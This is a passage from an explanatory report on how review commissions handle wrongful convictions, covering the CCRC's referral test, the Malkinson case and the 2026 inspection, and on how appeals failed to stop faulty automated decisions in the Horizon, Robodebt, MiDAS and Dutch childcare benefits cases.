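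In its 2025 consultation paper, the Law Commission provisionally proposed replacing the real possibility test for convictions with one that does not depend on prediction. Penney Lewis, the commissioner responsible for criminal law, wants the CCRC to "first form its own view" about whether the conviction is safe. Of the 35 people and organisations who had answered an earlier question about the test, 34 thought that it hindered the correction of miscarriages of justice. Zellick notes that the exception was the Crown Prosecution Service, which he thinks is unlikely to want more referrals. The near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because people with a grievance against the system have the most reason to respond to such a consultation. Prisoners sent 89 of the 158 responses to the earlier paper as a whole.

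The Law Commission listed several possible replacements. The CCRC could refer a case if a miscarriage of justice may have occurred, if a referral would be in the interests of justice, if there are arguable grounds of appeal, or if the conviction is or may be unsafe. APPEAL would let it refer a case that meets any of the last three tests.

The choice of test would matter in Marcus's case if the commissioners believed the betting records but expected the judges to reject them because of his lawyer's oversight. They would have to refuse him under the present test, but could refer him if the question were whether his conviction may be unsafe. Under an interests of justice test they could refer or refuse him, because some commissioners might think it pointless to send him to a court that would refuse to look at his evidence. And if the CCRC must only form its own view "first", it could still go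 on to predict what the court would decide.

In a speech to criminal appeal lawyers, reported in The Justice Gap's *Law Commission*, Lewis disagreed with opponents of change, who have long warned that a looser test would swamp the courts. She saw nothing in the CCRC's behaviour to suggest that it would start referring hopeless cases, but she expected some people it had already turned down to apply again. That could be a serious problem for the CCRC, even if the courts coped. By September 2024, it had closed more than 30,000 cases without a referral. If one in twenty of those led to a new application, the CCRC would receive about 1,500 extra applications, more than it completed in 2025–26.

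The proposals are provisional. In *Criminal Proceedings*, a written answer to Parliament in December 2025, justice minister Davies-Jones (2025) expected the final report by late 2026 and promised only that the government would consider it. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), published in June, still gave 2026 as the date. As of early December 2026 there was no sign of the final report, so nobody outside the Law Commission knows which test, if any, it will recommend.

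### How other commissions divide the decision

Parliament would have precedent for dropping the real possibility test. The statutes for five other commissions set different tests, and some also give the commission more power over what happens next.

| Commission, and when it began work | Test for reopening or referring a case | What happens next | How a case can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 1997 | There is a real possibility that the court would not uphold the conviction or sentence | An appeal court decides | An application, or the commission's own initiative |
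| Scotland, 1999 | A miscarriage of justice may have occurred, and a referral is in the interests of justice | The High Court decides the appeal | An application, or the commission's own initiative |
| Norway, 2004 | Mainly, new evidence or circumstances seem capable of leading to an acquittal or a much lighter penalty | The commission reopens the case, and a court tries it again | A petition from the convicted person or from prosecutors |
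| North Carolina, 2007 | There is enough evidence of factual innocence to merit judicial review | Three judges decide whether the person has proved innocence | A claim from the convicted person or their lawyer, a court or a public agency |
| New Zealand, 2020 | A referral is in the interests of justice | An appeal court decides | An application, though the commission can make initial inquiries itself |
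| Canada, not yet open | There are reasonable grounds to believe that a miscarriage of justice may have occurred, and acting is in the interests of justice | The commission orders a new trial or refers the case to a court of appeal | An application by or for the convicted person |

Scotland's test comes closest to what the English critics want, because its commission decides for itself whether a miscarriage of justice may have occurred. But the statute also requires the commission to consider the need for finality when it decides whether a referral is in the interests of justice. It could therefore conclude that Marcus may have suffered a miscarriage and still not refer his case. For several years after 2010, the High Court could also reject a referral without hearing the appeal. The Scottish Parliament has since removed that power.

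New Zealand's commission must still consider an appeal's prospects, along with several other factors, but APPEAL explains that it can make its own assessment of whether a referral is justified. This seems a sensible compromise. The commission would have to think about the court's likely response in Marcus's case, but could still refer him if it thought the judges were likely to be wrong. The commission can also open a general inquiry into a practice or policy that may be causing miscarriages of justice, which would be useful to a body looking for systemic errors.

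Norway goes further by leaving the decision to reopen a case to the commission itself. Its five members still have to forecast whether new evidence could lead to an acquittal, but they do not need an appeal court to agree. If they reopen the case, a different court of the same rank as the original retries it. Marcus would get a new trial, with the betting records in evidence, and the judges who had refused him permission to appeal would have no say in whether it took place.

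A commission with this power may still not use it. Viggo Kristiansen spent about two decades in prison for the rape and murder of two girls in southern Norway. The Norwegian commission turned down his earlier petitions before voting three to two in 2021 to reopen his case, and a court acquitted him the following year. No appeal court had stood in the way of the earlier petitions, so the commission cannot have refused them out of deference to one, and it can be reluctant to disturb a verdict for its own reasons.

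In December 2024, Canada's Parliament passed a law to set up a similar arrangement, but the government only began recruiting commissioners in November 2026. Until they start work, the justice minister continues to decide applications under the old system, in which a miscarriage of justice must be likely, not merely possible.

North Carolina's Innocence Inquiry Commission has the narrowest remit. It considers only people convicted of felonies, the more serious crimes, who say they had no criminal responsibility for what happened. They must have credible evidence of innocence that no court has considered, and must give up legal protections such as the confidentiality of what they told their lawyers about the case. At least five of the eight commissioners must vote to send a case to a panel of three judges, or all eight if the person pleaded guilty. The judges must then all find clear and convincing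 evidence of innocence.

Marcus could bring a claim in North Carolina, since he says he was across town. But someone whose trial was grossly unfair and who could not prove innocence would get no help from the commission and would have to rely on the ordinary courts. North Carolina's approach gives successful claimants a formal finding of innocence, which an English appeal does not, but it probably leaves out many people whose convictions should be quashed.

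An AI review body would also have to settle its threshold for reopening a decision and who decides next. A predictive test makes sense only if there is an established court or tribunal whose ruling the body can predict. Where there is none, as with many companies' hiring decisions, the body would have to either reopen the decision itself, as Norway's commission does, or refer it to a new tribunal.

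The commissions' referral rates are a poor basis for choosing a test, because a high rate might reflect either a generous test or a country with more mistakes to find. The commissions also handle different cases. The CCRC's 45 referrals in 2025–26 came from a caseload that included magistrates' court convictions and complaints about sentences, neither of which North Carolina's commission accepts. In England, applicants must normally have tried to appeal first, whereas the Scottish commission can refer a case whether or not the High Court has already heard an appeal. Norway counts decisions to reopen a case, while England counts referrals to an appeal court, and the courts receiving those cases apply different standards. Funding, access to lawyers and the quality of the original trials differ too.

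A better experiment would compare two tests within the same commission. If Parliament replaced the real possibility test, researchers could compare referrals before and after the change, although people refused under the old test would reapply and distort the figures for the first few years. Without a change in the law, the CCRC could give a sample of closed files to two groups of commissioners who had never seen them. One group would apply the present test, and the other would decide whether the conviction may be unsafe. If both groups picked the same cases, Zellick would have a strong argument for keeping the present test.

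## Why have review commissions missed wrongful convictions?

A better referral test would not help a commission that never finds the evidence. In the CCRC's best-known failure, the evidence that eventually cleared the prisoner was in a police file and on the victim's clothing all the time he was asking for help.

### Andrew Malkinson's three applications

Andrew Malkinson received a life sentence for rape in March 2004, with a minimum term of seven years. The prosecution relied entirely on disputed identification evidence, according to The Justice Gap, and he served 17 years because insisting on his innocence kept him from getting parole.

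The jury that convicted Malkinson never saw photographs of the victim's hands, which Greater Manchester Police had not disclosed. UK Human Rights Blog's *Seventeen years* (2023) explains that the photographs contradicted a medical report about which of her fingernails was damaged, and would have given much more weight to Malkinson's lack of scratches. The police had also not disclosed the previous convictions of prosecution witnesses. The Court of Appeal dismissed his first appeal in 2006.

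He applied to the CCRC in 2009. The Press and Journal reports that DNA evidence had been available since 2007 but had matched nobody on the police database. Such evidence is easy to undervalue because it doesn't identify the culprit, but if the DNA came from the attacker, it can still rule out the man in prison.

The CCRC took three years to refuse him. It knew about the DNA and the disputed identifications, but it did not obtain the police file and missed chances to get fuller DNA results. Mountford Chambers' *Independent review by Chris Henley KC* (2024), a summary by Henley's own chambers, lists both failures and adds that staff did not properly understand what the DNA findings meant. Almost nothing happened on the case for months at a time. The CCRC also considered cost, and internal logs quoted in The Independent's *Officials refused to examine DNA in wrongful conviction rape case* include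 a warning that "further work would be extremely costly".

Malkinson applied again in 2018, and the CCRC refused him again in 2020. This time there were concerns that the police had broken the official code of practice when they obtained the identification evidence. Henley thought these concerns should have prompted the CCRC to get the police file, but it still did not do so. DNA techniques had also advanced since the first refusal, and he thought the CCRC should have ordered new tests on its own initiative.

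After the Court of Appeal published its judgment in 2023, the CCRC explained that current DNA techniques had not been available at the time of the first application, and that the second application had concentrated on the identification procedure. It said it had "focused on the submissions made to us" in each review, but "knowing what we know now" it would have sought the undisclosed police evidence. The point about DNA techniques has some force, although Henley found that fuller results were obtainable even in 2009. It does not explain why the CCRC did not seek the police file, since the photographs in it could be examined without new techniques. Hindsight does not explain this either, because an investigator has to read a file to know what it contains.

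Considering only what the applicant submits is a poor rule for a review body when most applicants have no lawyer. Malkinson could not have told the CCRC about photographs that the police had never disclosed.

Malkinson's lawyers at APPEAL arranged the crucial first DNA tests without the CCRC's help, and they uncovered the photographs and the witnesses' convictions. He applied to the CCRC for a third time in 2021. It again failed to obtain the police file, and The Justice Gap reports that internal documents show it was considering a third refusal in 2022. Further testing overseen by the CCRC then matched the DNA to another man on the database. The CCRC referred the case in January 2023, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions that July. The other man was convicted in April 2026, according to HMCPSI.

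### A mistake the CCRC had made before

Victor Nealon went to prison for attempted rape in 1997, also on disputed identification evidence. The CCRC turned him down twice. His lawyers then commissioned tests that found another man's DNA in possible saliva stains on the victim's clothing. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in December 2013, after he too had spent more than 17 years in prison.

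According to ITV's *Wrongly jailed Andrew Malkinson ‘could have been freed decade earlier’ review finds* (2024), Henley believed that the court would have quashed Malkinson's conviction almost ten years earlier if the CCRC had properly understood and followed the Nealon judgment. But the CCRC had already rejected Malkinson's application in 2012, the year before that judgment, so someone would have had to go back to a closed case to apply it promptly.

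According to The Justice Gap, a 2013 report called for a "trawl for similar cases" in which the CCRC had missed DNA evidence, and in 2014 the journalist Bob Woffinden urged the CCRC to apply the lessons of Nealon's case to Malkinson's. Whatever the CCRC did in response, Malkinson was still in prison when he applied again in 2018. A decade after the 2013 report, Henley had to recommend that the CCRC review all its previous cases for new DNA opportunities, which it has since begun to do.

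That was one of nine recommendations in Henley's report, which the CCRC had commissioned. The CCRC accepted them all when it published the report in July 2024. They include annual training for all staff in interpreting DNA evidence, and a "full written justification" for any decision not to obtain a police file, according to the New Law Journal (2024). Henley also wanted the CCRC to work more closely with applicants and their lawyers, to return to issues from earlier applications when someone reapplied, and to hold regular face-to-face meetings where group leaders could check progress. He thought the government should give the CCRC more money.

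Another recommendation was to track and revisit forensic enquiries that had led nowhere. The CCRC would need to keep track of tests that had produced no DNA profile or only a partial one, and of complete profiles that had matched nobody, based on a question from Lord Sandhurst in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Cases Review Commission Debate* (2025). Malkinson's DNA evidence had no match in 2007, so such a system might have brought his case back without a new application.

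The recommendation on police files is modest because it lets investigators give a written reason instead of requesting a file. An overworked investigator could write a plausible paragraph and move on. But requesting every file would be expensive, and public bodies are already slow to respond. A supervisor could at least challenge a written reason.

Henley examined one case, and he knew how it had ended, so his review cannot show how often the CCRC makes such mistakes. He found it "almost impossible to believe" that this was the only mistake of its kind. The known failures are probably not typical, because DNA exposed the mistakes in Malkinson's and Nealon's cases, and many crimes leave no DNA that could show who committed them.

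Peter Sullivan waited far longer than either man. The Court of Appeal overturned his murder conviction in May 2025, after he had spent 38 years in prison, according to The Independent's *MPs demand ‘root and branch reform’ of Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2025). The CCRC opened about ten years into his imprisonment, so it cannot be responsible for the whole delay. But in the Ministry of Justice's *Leadership of the Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2025), the government agreed with MPs that his case and Malkinson's showed how important the CCRC's role was.

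Later in May 2025, the House of Commons Justice Committee concluded that the CCRC's leadership had shown "a remarkable inability to learn from its own mistakes". The committee's *CCRC leadership ‘unable to learn from its own mistakes’* adds that this was despite the CCRC being designed to identify failures in the criminal justice system. The MPs had questioned the chief executive and the director of casework, and received many letters from people who had worked with or for the organisation, according to the committee's *Leadership of the Criminal Cases Review Commission*. This is reasonable evidence of how the leadership responded to Henley's review, but weaker evidence of the quality of ordinary casework, which someone would have to assess by reading a sample of files.

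### The first inspection

When the CCRC (2026) responded to HMCPSI's report in July 2026, its chair acknowledged that nobody had inspected the CCRC's processes in almost 30 years. The inspectors had planned to read at least 18 files and watch three reviews in progress, but decided it would be more useful to read 60 files. They chose the files at random from the six casework groups, while keeping a mix of case types. All but one came from cases closed in 2025. After training in the real possibility test, the inspectors assessed the files against 57 questions. They also interviewed staff.

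HMCPSI judged that the case review managers had reached the right recommendation in all 60 cases. It still made 34 recommendations of its own, and the CCRC accepted all of them.

The detailed results are less reassuring than that headline. In six of the 29 cases that went to a full review, the case review manager missed further reasonable lines of enquiry. Fifteen of the 56 draft statements of reasons fell below the expected standard, four of them seriously. Commissioners corrected three of those four before the applicant saw them. In the fourth, the investigator had misunderstood part of the chronology from the start, and the commissioner did not notice. The inspectors also disagreed with one early assessment among 12 repeat applications and one among 27 no-appeal cases. These may have been the same case. A senior manager corrected the mistake in the repeat application by sending it for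 a full review.

So "right in all 60 cases" describes the final outcomes, not every judgement along the way. It is also hard to know whether a recommendation was right if the investigator missed a reasonable enquiry, because the inspectors could not know what that enquiry would have found. They could judge only whether the conclusion followed from the evidence in the file and whether an obvious enquiry was missing. Someone inspecting the CCRC's first Malkinson file might well have asked why the CCRC had not obtained the police file, but the photographs would not have been in the file they were inspecting.

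### How many mistakes could 60 files miss?

Even if the inspectors could recognise every mistake, finding none in a random sample of 60 cases would, by the usual statistical convention, be compatible with the CCRC getting up to about 5% of its cases wrong. If the CCRC gets a proportion *p* of its cases wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of error-free cases, gives almost the same answer (3/60, or 5%).

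Only 29 of the 60 files were full reviews. Administrators had closed four applications that were outside the CCRC's powers, and the other 27 never went beyond triage. For full reviews, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore 3/29, or about 10%. That rate would mean nearly 70 wrong decisions among the 665 detailed reviews that the CCRC completed in 2025–26, compared with about 33 at 5%, the limit based on all 60 files.

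The limit is higher still for difficult cases. Finding no errors in the six type 3 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 39%, calculated with the full formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few files. The sample sets no limit for type 4 cases because none had closed in the period.

These are upper limits, and the true number of mistakes could be zero. They are also approximate, because the inspectors balanced the sample by case type instead of drawing it purely at random. But they show that finding no mistakes in a small sample is weak evidence against rare ones. If one refusal in a hundred were seriously wrong, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 49 recommendations to refuse in the sample was a mistake. The same error rate across all the cases the CCRC now closes without a referral would mean about 14 people wrongly refused each year. The inspectors would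 have needed about 300 files with no mistakes to be confident that the error rate was below 1%.

### Was the inspection too limited?

Critics immediately objected to the inspection. In The Justice Gap's *Scepticism over ‘limited’ CPS inspection of CCRC* (2026), Emma Torr of APPEAL said the inspection "completely fails to consider complex appeal cases" and that appeal lawyers did not recognise a CCRC that pursued every line of inquiry. Glyn Maddocks, director of the Future Justice Project, welcomed many of the recommendations but thought the inspection had too little money and time to examine the CCRC's problems properly. The CCRC paid £75,000 for the inspection.

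The critics are right that six type 3 cases are too few, although the inspectors did not choose an unusually easy sample. Type 3 cases made up about a fifth of the full reviews they read, compared with 9% of the CCRC's open review cases in March 2026. A more serious problem is that the sample included no type 4 cases. A sample of closed files also tends to miss cases that have become stuck. Anthony Rogers, the chief inspector, told reporters that he had seen no evidence of the CCRC "parking" difficult cases, but only six of the files came from reviews that had lasted more than two years.

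Dennis Eady, who runs Cardiff University's Innocence Project, compared having the prosecution inspectorate, HMCPSI, inspect the review commission with asking polluters to check on the agency responsible for clean water. He argued that prosecutors' failure to filter out weak cases is a primary cause of wrongful convictions. His comparison is a little unfair, because HMCPSI is independent of the prosecutors it inspects. But people who have spent their careers assessing prosecution files may share some of the assumptions that a review commission should question.

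The inspection also did not cover the commissioners' decisions. Rogers said this was because commissioners are independent, like judges. The inspectors therefore assessed staff recommendations but not how well commissioners decide whether to accept them. A future inspection would need a way to examine the commissioners' work without telling them how to decide individual cases.

Eady also objected to the inspectors' suggestion that the CCRC should ask whether an exhaustive investigation is proportionate and affordable, calling this the kind of "managerial" thinking behind the CCRC's failings. Henley's complaint was the opposite of the inspectors', but both could be right, because an investigator with no clear idea of what could change the outcome may pursue irrelevant records and overlook the police file. An AI review body could require both the inspectors' written strategy and Henley's written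 reasons for leaving out an important enquiry.

### Checking the wrong things

The CCRC already had several checks on its casework, but most of them measured time or paperwork. Every month, its quality team reviews a random 10% of recently closed cases, about 13 on average. It samples only refusals by a single commissioner, which make up most of the decisions that could have missed a wrongful conviction. The team checks whether the language is clear and whether staff followed procedures, but not whether the reasoning is correct. Its members told the inspectors that they lacked the expertise to judge the reasoning. Typical findings include unsigned documents and missing update letters.

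If qualified people assessed the substance of those 13 cases a month, the CCRC would have about 300 results within two years, enough to detect an error rate well below the limits the inspection could set. These assessments would cost more than checking signatures but would not require a new sampling system.

Other checks start once a case has been open for a set time. A group leader is supposed to scrutinise any review that has lasted ten months. In the inspectors' sample, 18 cases were due this scrutiny. Seven did not receive it, and in eight of the other 11 it did nothing useful to move the case forward. After two years, a committee considers whether staff have completed their tasks and what is causing the delay, but not whether the tasks are necessary. The CCRC also has a procedure for asking a colleague to challenge an investigator's reasoning, but the inspectors found no sign of its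 use in any of the 60 files.

In September 2023, government auditors approved the general design of the CCRC's quality checks but suggested adding a second layer of review to test whether managers were ensuring that investigators pursued the right enquiries. Nearly three years later, HMCPSI still found no effective check of that kind. This delay is stronger evidence for the Justice Committee's conclusion about learning than the letters it received, because the auditors had made a specific written suggestion.

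### Four ways to miss a case

The failures in these cases need different remedies. One failure is not seeking the evidence, as when the CCRC did not obtain the police file in Malkinson's case. Stronger legal powers would not have solved this, because the CCRC could already demand the file, and a second person rereading the same papers might not have noticed what was missing. A review body could detect more of these failures by giving a few randomly chosen refusals to a new investigator who is allowed to make fresh enquiries. In an AI case, the investigator might obtain and test the software even though the applicant had complained only about a wrong figure.

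The CCRC can also misread evidence it already has, as it did with the DNA in Malkinson's first application. HMCPSI found that investigators had not properly evaluated fresh material in two of the 14 reviews where the question arose. Internal legal guidance was relevant in ten cases, but the files showed that staff had considered it in only five. Some investigators relied on interns' legal research that no qualified lawyer had checked. More evidence would not help an investigator who cannot interpret it. An AI review body would have a similar problem if it obtained a model's test results but had nobody who could judge the quality of the tests.

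A CCRC refusal that was reasonable at the time can become wrong when the science or the law changes. Yet in four of the 12 repeat applications in the sample, the investigator had not considered whether either had changed. The CCRC also treated new information inconsistently when it arrived after a case had closed. It opened a new application for one person with weak information but told another with very strong information to reapply formally.

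The CCRC rejected five applications from Clive Freeman, who was convicted of murder and arson in 1989, before it referred his case, according to The Justice Gap's *CCRC refers Clive Freeman convictions to the Court of Appeal*. His case shows how much can depend on a prisoner's willingness to keep applying, though the earlier refusals were not necessarily wrong, since a later application may contain better evidence. A commission could reduce that dependence by recording, with each refusal, what new evidence or developments would change its decision, and then searching those records when any appear.

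Finally, a commission can correct one case without learning anything that helps the next person. The CCRC has a forum for sharing lessons, but HMCPSI found that it dealt with particular cases and issues, and nobody analysed the quality of casework for recurring problems. When commissioners corrected a draft, the investigator's manager often never heard about it. This failure would do even more damage in a body that reviewed AI-driven decisions. Such a body could correct 500 payments to people on four-weekly pay without anyone noticing that the software was still making the same mistake.

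## Why did appeals fail to stop faulty automated decisions?

Appeal bodies have corrected individual cases while the software behind them went on making the same mistake. Australian tribunals did this for about three years under the Robodebt debt scheme, and Michigan judges did it for more than a year with the MiDAS fraud detection system. None of the people the Post Office prosecuted over shortfalls in its Horizon accounting software even won a criminal appeal at the time. Most of these systems ran on fixed rules written by programmers, so the difficulty of understanding machine learning does not explain the failures.

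### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon software in its branches in 1999. The software recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches as independent businesses, had to count the cash and stock and make up any shortfall themselves. The CCRC's *Post Office ‘Horizon’ Cases* explains that Horizon had no option to dispute a figure, so a sub-postmaster had to accept it before starting the next month's accounts.

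Suppose a branch had £20,000 in its safe, but a bug made Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, show £24,000. The sub-postmaster had to cover the £4,000 difference with her own money. If she couldn't, and recorded the missing £4,000 as present so she could keep trading, she might have committed false accounting. According to the Law Commission, the Post Office prosecuted at least 736 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2014.

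Sub-postmasters could appeal like anyone else, but they needed evidence against Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in these cases. The Criminal Cases Review Commission later asked the government's chief law officer and a parliamentary committee to have this combination of roles reviewed. As prosecutor, the Post Office had a duty to disclose the faults it knew about. Instead, it told defendants that the system was robust. Its call-centre staff had instructions to tell sub-postmasters that nobody else was having problems.

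The Post Office had early warnings. Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster, complained to it in 2000, according to Computer Weekly, which published seven sub-postmasters' accounts in 2009. In 2012, after Members of Parliament took up the issue, the Post Office began a review and hired the forensic accountants Second Sight. They did not get all the information they asked for, but still concluded that Horizon could be "systemically flawed from a user's perspective". The prosecutions had ended by 2015, but the convictions stood.

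The CCRC received its first Horizon applications in March 2015 and made no referrals for five years. It had 27 applications under review in 2015 and 61 by 2020. Its staff collected a large amount of material from the Post Office, met a whistleblower who had worked for Fujitsu, and hired forensic accountants to examine Horizon's transaction logs. Meanwhile, 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software defects had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The CCRC announced its first 39 decisions to refer in March 2020, three months after his second judgment. The CCRC may have been close to referring the cases anyway, but the sub-postmasters proved the fault first through their own lawsuit.

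The CCRC argued that the prosecutions were an abuse of process. This argument suited a fault shared by many cases because it did not require proof that a bug had caused each shortfall. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal agreed that a trial could not have been fair if Horizon data was essential to the case and there was no independent evidence of a loss. The ruling also helped people who had pleaded guilty, because the court held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had led to their pleas. The court quashed 39 convictions and upheld three in which the Horizon data had not been essential. Once the judges had settled the question about the software, the main remaining question was how far each conviction had depended on Horizon.

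But people still had to come forward one by one. The CCRC cannot review a conviction unless the convicted person authorises it, so it contacted more than 300 people whose convictions might have relied on Horizon. By September 2023, courts had overturned the convictions of 91 people (CCRC, 2023), about one in eight of those the Post Office had prosecuted. Most of the others no longer needed to apply after Parliament quashed their convictions by statute in 2024.

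The same process has begun with Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program that ran from floppy disks. In December 2024 the government accepted an independent report's finding that Capture, too, could well have created shortfalls, and told people to apply to the CCRC. The CCRC made its first Capture referral in October 2025. Lord Beamish, who had campaigned on the issue, thought there were fewer than 30 such cases and that all the convictions should be overturned together. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), he complained that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. He said that in one case before the court, the convicted woman had died and her elderly husband was still waiting.

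### The presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters also faced a rule of evidence that favoured computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69, and Parliament did. The repeal took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

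In principle, a defendant can easily displace the presumption that a computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that once a defendant shows the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove it was working. Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* also describes the threshold as low. In practice, a sub-postmaster needed evidence such as Horizon's error logs to raise that doubt, and she had no access to them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists other obstacles, including the cost of a challenge and lawyers' and judges' lack of technical knowledge.

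Section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters, because the Post Office was willing to present Horizon as robust and could have given the courts the same assurance. But it would have had to prove in every trial that Horizon was working properly, and defence lawyers could have cross-examined whoever gave the assurance. The presumption that computers work properly removed that requirement, though the Post Office's failure to disclose known faults probably did more harm.

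Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly between January and April 2025. It wanted any change to cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages. It also wanted to exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result. Governments have been wary because almost all criminal cases rely on some computer evidence, so a heavier burden on prosecutors could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron draws the opposite conclusion in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, asking how evidence that is so pervasive can "remain above the law".

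In February 2026, members of the House of Lords debated an amendment to bring back section 69. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot had met the minister by the next debate, in March, and expected her to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules rather than legislation. These rules govern how courts manage criminal cases, and changing them would leave the presumption in place. New rules might make prosecutors reveal known faults sooner, but Kidron asked how defendants would argue their case "without having proper access to the system". The presumption applies to criminal trials, so reforming it would not directly help someone like Dana.

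### Robodebt

Australia launched its Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, some dating back to 2010–11. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave their earnings for the whole year. The software spread the annual figure evenly across the year, a method called income averaging, and issued debt notices based on the result.

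An invented example shows how this could create a false debt. Sam has no job for the first 13 fortnights of the year. He correctly reports no earnings and receives the full benefit of $600 a fortnight. Then he finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the year he has earned $26,000, which the software divides by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above $200. Someone earning $1,000 would lose $400, so the software calculates that Sam was overpaid by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights when he had no job. It bills him $5,200, though he owes nothing.

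As with Dana's wages, every figure in Sam's file is accurate. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of the year often have uneven earnings. Sam could clear himself with payslips and bank statements if he still had them several years later. Some people could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

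The robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $2,000 each (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. The same article mentions legal advice from 2014 that averaging would not be lawful. Officials knew of the problem before the launch, and according to LSJ, the Department of Social Services repeatedly raised the need for a change in the law in early 2015.

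People who disputed a Robodebt debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2016, its members questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, rejected the method in several cases in 2017. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, did not appeal and kept using averaging for everyone else. The royal commission into Robodebt later found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

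The department had good reason not to appeal when it lost. An appeal to the tribunal's more authoritative second tier would have made the cases public, and journalists and other claimants could have read why averaging was unlawful. Only the department could have taken the argument there, because Sam had won and so had nothing to appeal.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read a key tribunal decision. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and her staff had other work, but one person could have searched the decisions for the word "averaging" and sent the results to a lawyer.

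Robodebt had already drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In its response to the royal commission, the Australian Government acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme much earlier, and accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle. Several are meant to prevent officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again.

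### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in late 2013. It decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. A state report described it as designed to work "without human intervention", according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). State auditors found that MiDAS had approved and paid claims, then reversed the approvals and demanded the money back. Innocent people faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars.

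MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate may not hold for the cases the state had not reviewed. Estimates of the number of people wrongly accused range from at least 20,000 to the 40,000 reported by Bridge Michigan.

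People could appeal the agency's fraud findings to an administrative law judge. Judges upheld the findings in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But state auditors found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so many of them could not appeal in time.

By the spring of 2014, claimants were showing judges records that disproved the accusations. The claimants had already sent these records to the agency, but MiDAS had not taken them into account. Government Technology reports that some data had not transferred properly from the old system and some was permanently lost. In July 2014, within a year of MiDAS's launch, Judge Nancy Bondar dismissed one accusation and wrote that the agency had issued the notice "in error due to the MiDAS system". She had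 identified a cause shared by other cases, but her decision cleared only one person.

More than a year later, in autumn 2015, the agency said employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings. By then, local television reporters had been covering the false accusations for months. Two critical audits followed in 2016, and the state agreed to wider reforms in 2017. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had waited ten years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

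### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered parents to repay childcare benefits, in a scandal that affected tens of thousands of families. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authority's algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. This system is harder to classify than the other three because a risk score helped officials choose which families to investigate, but the officials' strict reading of the law determined what those families had to repay.

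Parents could object and then go to court. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted that parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. A parent could therefore prove that a mistake was trivial and still lose. Parents were also unlikely to discover that their nationality had helped to trigger an investigation, because they would have needed to see the risk model or compare their case with many others.

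The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, and an audit confirmed the discrimination in 2019. The cabinet resigned in 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, and compensation has been under way since then. A review body applying a version of the real possibility test could have done little for these parents before October 2019, because it would have correctly predicted that the Council of State would rule against them.

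### When the system is a learned model

In November 2023, patients and their families sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. They say the company used the model's estimates to cut off care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth says the model only advises the people who make the decisions.

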